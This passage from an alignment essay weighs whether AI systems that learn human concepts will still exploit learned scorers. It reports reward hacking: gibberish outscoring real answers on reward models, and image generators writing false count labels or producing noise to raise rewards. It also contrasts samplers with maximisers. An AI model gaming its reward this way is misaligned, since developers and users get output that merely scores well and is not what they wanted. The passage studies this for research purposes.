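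Results from reward models show how much the condition matters. The optimised gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model, although the answers were better. An error of at most ε on each response could produce that gap only if ε were at least about 13 points. The guarantee would then allow a loss of about 26 points, which is more than the 21-point gap between GPT-5's answers and random tokens, so it would not rule out an optimiser ending up with something worse than random text.

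In the discussion of Jenner and Treutlein's response, one of them said that larger pretrained models should make it easier to get outputs that people approve of, and that developers can often notice when a model fails at this. The two do not claim that learning from examples is hopeless, but they are more concerned about outputs that people wrongly approve of. The same author suggested that optimising imperfect measures may still be improving the world today but could start to make it worse, so that its effect follows an upside-down U. Gao and colleagues' gold scores follow the same shape on a much smaller scale.

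### Would the AI not know, or not care?

The argument about faces led to a dispute over what Yudkowsky had predicted. Realistic faces would count against him if he had predicted that machines would fail to learn complicated human concepts, but they would be irrelevant if he had predicted that a machine would understand people's values without sharing them.

One commenter, who sided with Grace, took the first view. On this view, Yudkowsky and his colleagues doubted that anyone could train a machine to represent human values accurately while it was still weak enough to be given a goal. The commenter's main evidence was Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, which repeats the smiley-face prediction about Hibbard's plan. The commenter stressed that the plan depends on what a simple machine can learn early on, so it does not help that a superintelligence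 would eventually understand people.

An opponent replied that he had been telling people about every two weeks for ten years that the AI will know what they care about but won't care about it. He quoted a passage from the same 2011 paper in which Yudkowsky criticises Hibbard for assuming that no superintelligence would be stupid enough to misinterpret its code. The opponent took this to mean that Hibbard had confused being clever with having the right goals. He also cited a 2013 post by Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, which argued that an AI may know how to make itself safe and still not do so unless its programmers have first made it care about safety.

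Another participant thought the record was less clear and quoted *Magical Categories*, the 2008 essay with the tank parable. Yudkowsky writes there that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data can fully convey the boundary of a category like "good". On this view, the AI fails to care about goodness because its makers could not teach it what goodness is. The participant also quoted a passage where Yudkowsky mocks the idea of learning to play chess by training a neural network on winning and losing games. That passage now looks mistaken, since AlphaZero learned chess with a neural network by playing against itself.

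The opponent agreed that these were better quotations and that Yudkowsky's emphasis might have changed between 2008 and 2013. He pointed out that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, relied heavily on searching through possible moves as well as on a network trained on games. He thought AI systems had become better at learning vague human concepts at an early stage than Yudkowsky or most others had expected. The remaining dispute was about timing. The opponent doubted that an AI would come close to a full understanding of goodness while people could still change its goals.

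Work on reward models suggests a third possibility besides a machine that doesn't know what we want and one that knows but doesn't care. A reward model built from a language model scored the optimised gibberish above GPT-5's answers, though a language model could presumably recognise the gibberish as nonsense if asked. The network may have contained that knowledge without it determining the score. The fault would then lie in communication, as the 2008 essay says, even though the machine is not ignorant.

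The same distinction applies to a policy that exploits a reward model. The policy might have the information that its answer is worthless and produce it anyway, because training reinforced the answer. Muehlhauser told Hibbard in 2012 that better understanding does not by itself bring better motivation, and this is one reason why.

### Asking a language model about the smiley

More than 15 years after *Magical Categories* appeared, Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, bet that a language model would get the essay's central example right, the molecular smiley that people reject at once. He tried it and reported that the model did. He concluded that the essay had been too pessimistic about inductive bias, because the huge number of possible categories it counts is little evidence of which ones a network will learn.

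Paul Crowley replied that Yudkowsky would have expected this answer, because the developers had trained the model to write what raters score highly, and raters would score the correct answer highly. Another commenter objected that "what raters score highly" is a complicated human category of exactly the kind that the essay says examples can't convey. The commenter argued that if the essay were right, the model should have learned some other category and written strange text when given something unfamiliar. Crowley also assumes that language models aim at high ratings, but Turner has argued that current training doesn't produce systems with that aim.

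Turner's test is good evidence that a network can learn the distinction. It would have been hard to predict in 2008 that a machine trained mostly on ordinary text would draw this boundary where people do. But in the test, the model judges a smiley that someone else has described in plain English, and people had discussed this particular smiley online for years. A closer test of the original case would have an optimiser search for the image or description that the model rates as the best smile. The judges that gave full marks to a lone colon were also language models, and most of them agreed well with people on ordinary answers.

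### Image generators trained to raise a score

Researchers have since trained good image generators to maximise a score, which makes the argument about faces testable. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) started with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available diffusion model, which begins with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. They treated each step as an action, scored the finished picture, and made the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely.

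One of the rewards came from a model that can describe images, which judged how well each picture matched its prompt. Training improved the results for prompts such as an animal playing chess. The pictures also became more like cartoons, perhaps because most pictures of animals doing such things are cartoons.

The method failed when the prompts asked for a particular number of animals. The generator learned to add text resembling the requested number to the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and the scoring model treated the text as evidence that the number was right. In one example, garbled lettering that suggested "six turtles" appeared above a group of eight.

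This exploit looks a lot like the molecular smiley. In both cases the scorer accepts a symbol in place of the thing, whether a smiley for a smile or lettering for the number of turtles. A person would notice the mistake as soon as they counted the turtles. Still, the picture did show recognisable turtles, just as Grace's faces still had noses, so the generator had not lost its concept of a turtle.

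Another reward favoured pictures that were hard to compress and so made larger computer files. With enough training, the generator produced only noise. Noise really is hard to compress, so the scorer measured the goal correctly, but the goal was badly chosen, as with the perfect smile recogniser in Yudkowsky's essay. This result is therefore not evidence about errors in learned categories. Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such failures, so they inspected the pictures and kept the last version of the generator before the quality visibly declined.

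Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging later result in *Flow-GRPO*. They trained a newer version of Stable Diffusion to follow instructions about the number, colour and position of objects, using a learned object detector to help check each picture. The share of pictures that passed a benchmark of such instructions rose from 63% to 95%, and with a suitable KL penalty they saw little loss of quality or variety. Without the penalty, quality fell on this task, and the pictures converged on a single style in another task, where the reward was a model of people's preferences between images. The benchmark used the same kind of checks as the reward, so the rise to 95% may overstate the improvement, but the separate measures of quality suggest that the generator had not simply learned to draw junk.

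The choice of score and how hard the researchers optimised it determined whether a run produced better pictures or ended in noise or a single style. What the generator had learned about images can't explain the difference, because both experiments began with a generator that could already draw well. This supports Soares's claim that a good model of faces does not guarantee a good result from maximising a score. It also supports the reply that developers need not maximise the score that far.

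### Samplers and maximisers

The disagreement about faces is largely about whether advanced AI systems will be more like samplers or maximisers. A sampler, such as a face generator, produces typical examples from a distribution it has learned, while a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest. Bad optima matter much more for a maximiser, since a sampler will rarely produce them if they are rare in its distribution.

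Many systems fall between the two. Suppose a generator produces an image *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and a classifier gives a probability *c*(*x*) that the image is a face. Developers can use the classifier to steer the generator towards images with probabilities proportional to

*q*(*x*) × *c*(*x*)^*w*

where *w* is a weight that they choose. At *w* = 0 the classifier has no influence. At *w* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary rule for updating probabilities on the evidence that the image is a face. As *w* grows, the system comes closer to a maximiser. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the logarithm of *c*(*x*) as the reward and *w* equal to 1/β.

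Suppose, with invented figures, that nearly all of the generator's images are normal faces, and that the classifier gives each one a probability of 90%. It gives one grotesque image 99.99%, but the generator makes that image only once in a trillion images.

| Weight | Share of output that is the grotesque image |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 900 billion |
| 100 | about 1 in 27 million |
| 300 | 98% |

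Every row uses the same generator and classifier. The system seems to have learned faces very well at a weight of 1, but raising the weight to 300 leads to Soares's inhuman optimum. Developers of image generators normally use weights far below 300 because they want pictures that look right.

The best argument that future AI systems will be samplers starts from the fact that language models begin as samplers of human text, and their developers can choose how strongly to optimise them. One commenter suggested that future systems might plan the way diffusion models make images, by generating realistic futures and steering gently towards good ones. In existing planners of this type, the commenter said, giving the scorer more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. A developer who notices this has a good reason to reduce that influence.

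A related argument is that a mind can have a concept without seeking whatever triggers it most strongly. An image optimised to activate the face-detecting parts of a person's brain would probably look grotesque too, but people don't go looking for one. Another commenter gave the example of someone who wants a good relationship. They use their idea of one to choose between the plans they think of, but they don't search for the partner who would most strongly activate that idea, and wouldn't want to. A mind that works like this could have concepts with absurd optima and never pursue them. The argument is weaker for a policy in training, because the algorithm changes the policy to raise a separate network's score, whatever goals the policy has.

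The best argument for expecting maximisers is that people want results that aren't typical. The defender of Soares who wrote about essays argued that staying close to a learned distribution sacrifices quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces, because the generator's training data are full of them. The defender predicted that if developers trained a generator on every kind of image except faces, then used a classifier to steer it towards faces, the results would be poor or nightmarish. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this. It would be a good experiment, because the most valuable plans may be as absent from human records as faces would be from those images. Jenner and Treutlein argue that a system that reliably achieves what humanity as a whole can't must, almost by definition, use new and strange methods. Developers who want such systems have a reason to raise the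 weight.

The commenter who proposed diffusion planning answered that developers could retrain a planner on the results of its own plans, so that its distribution gradually came to include new things. People can plan for futures unlike anything in the past. Retraining would let a sampler go beyond its original data without a large weight at any one step. But it requires choosing which results to keep. If a learned scorer is used to choose them, its errors can accumulate from round to round, as they can with repeated best-of-n sampling.
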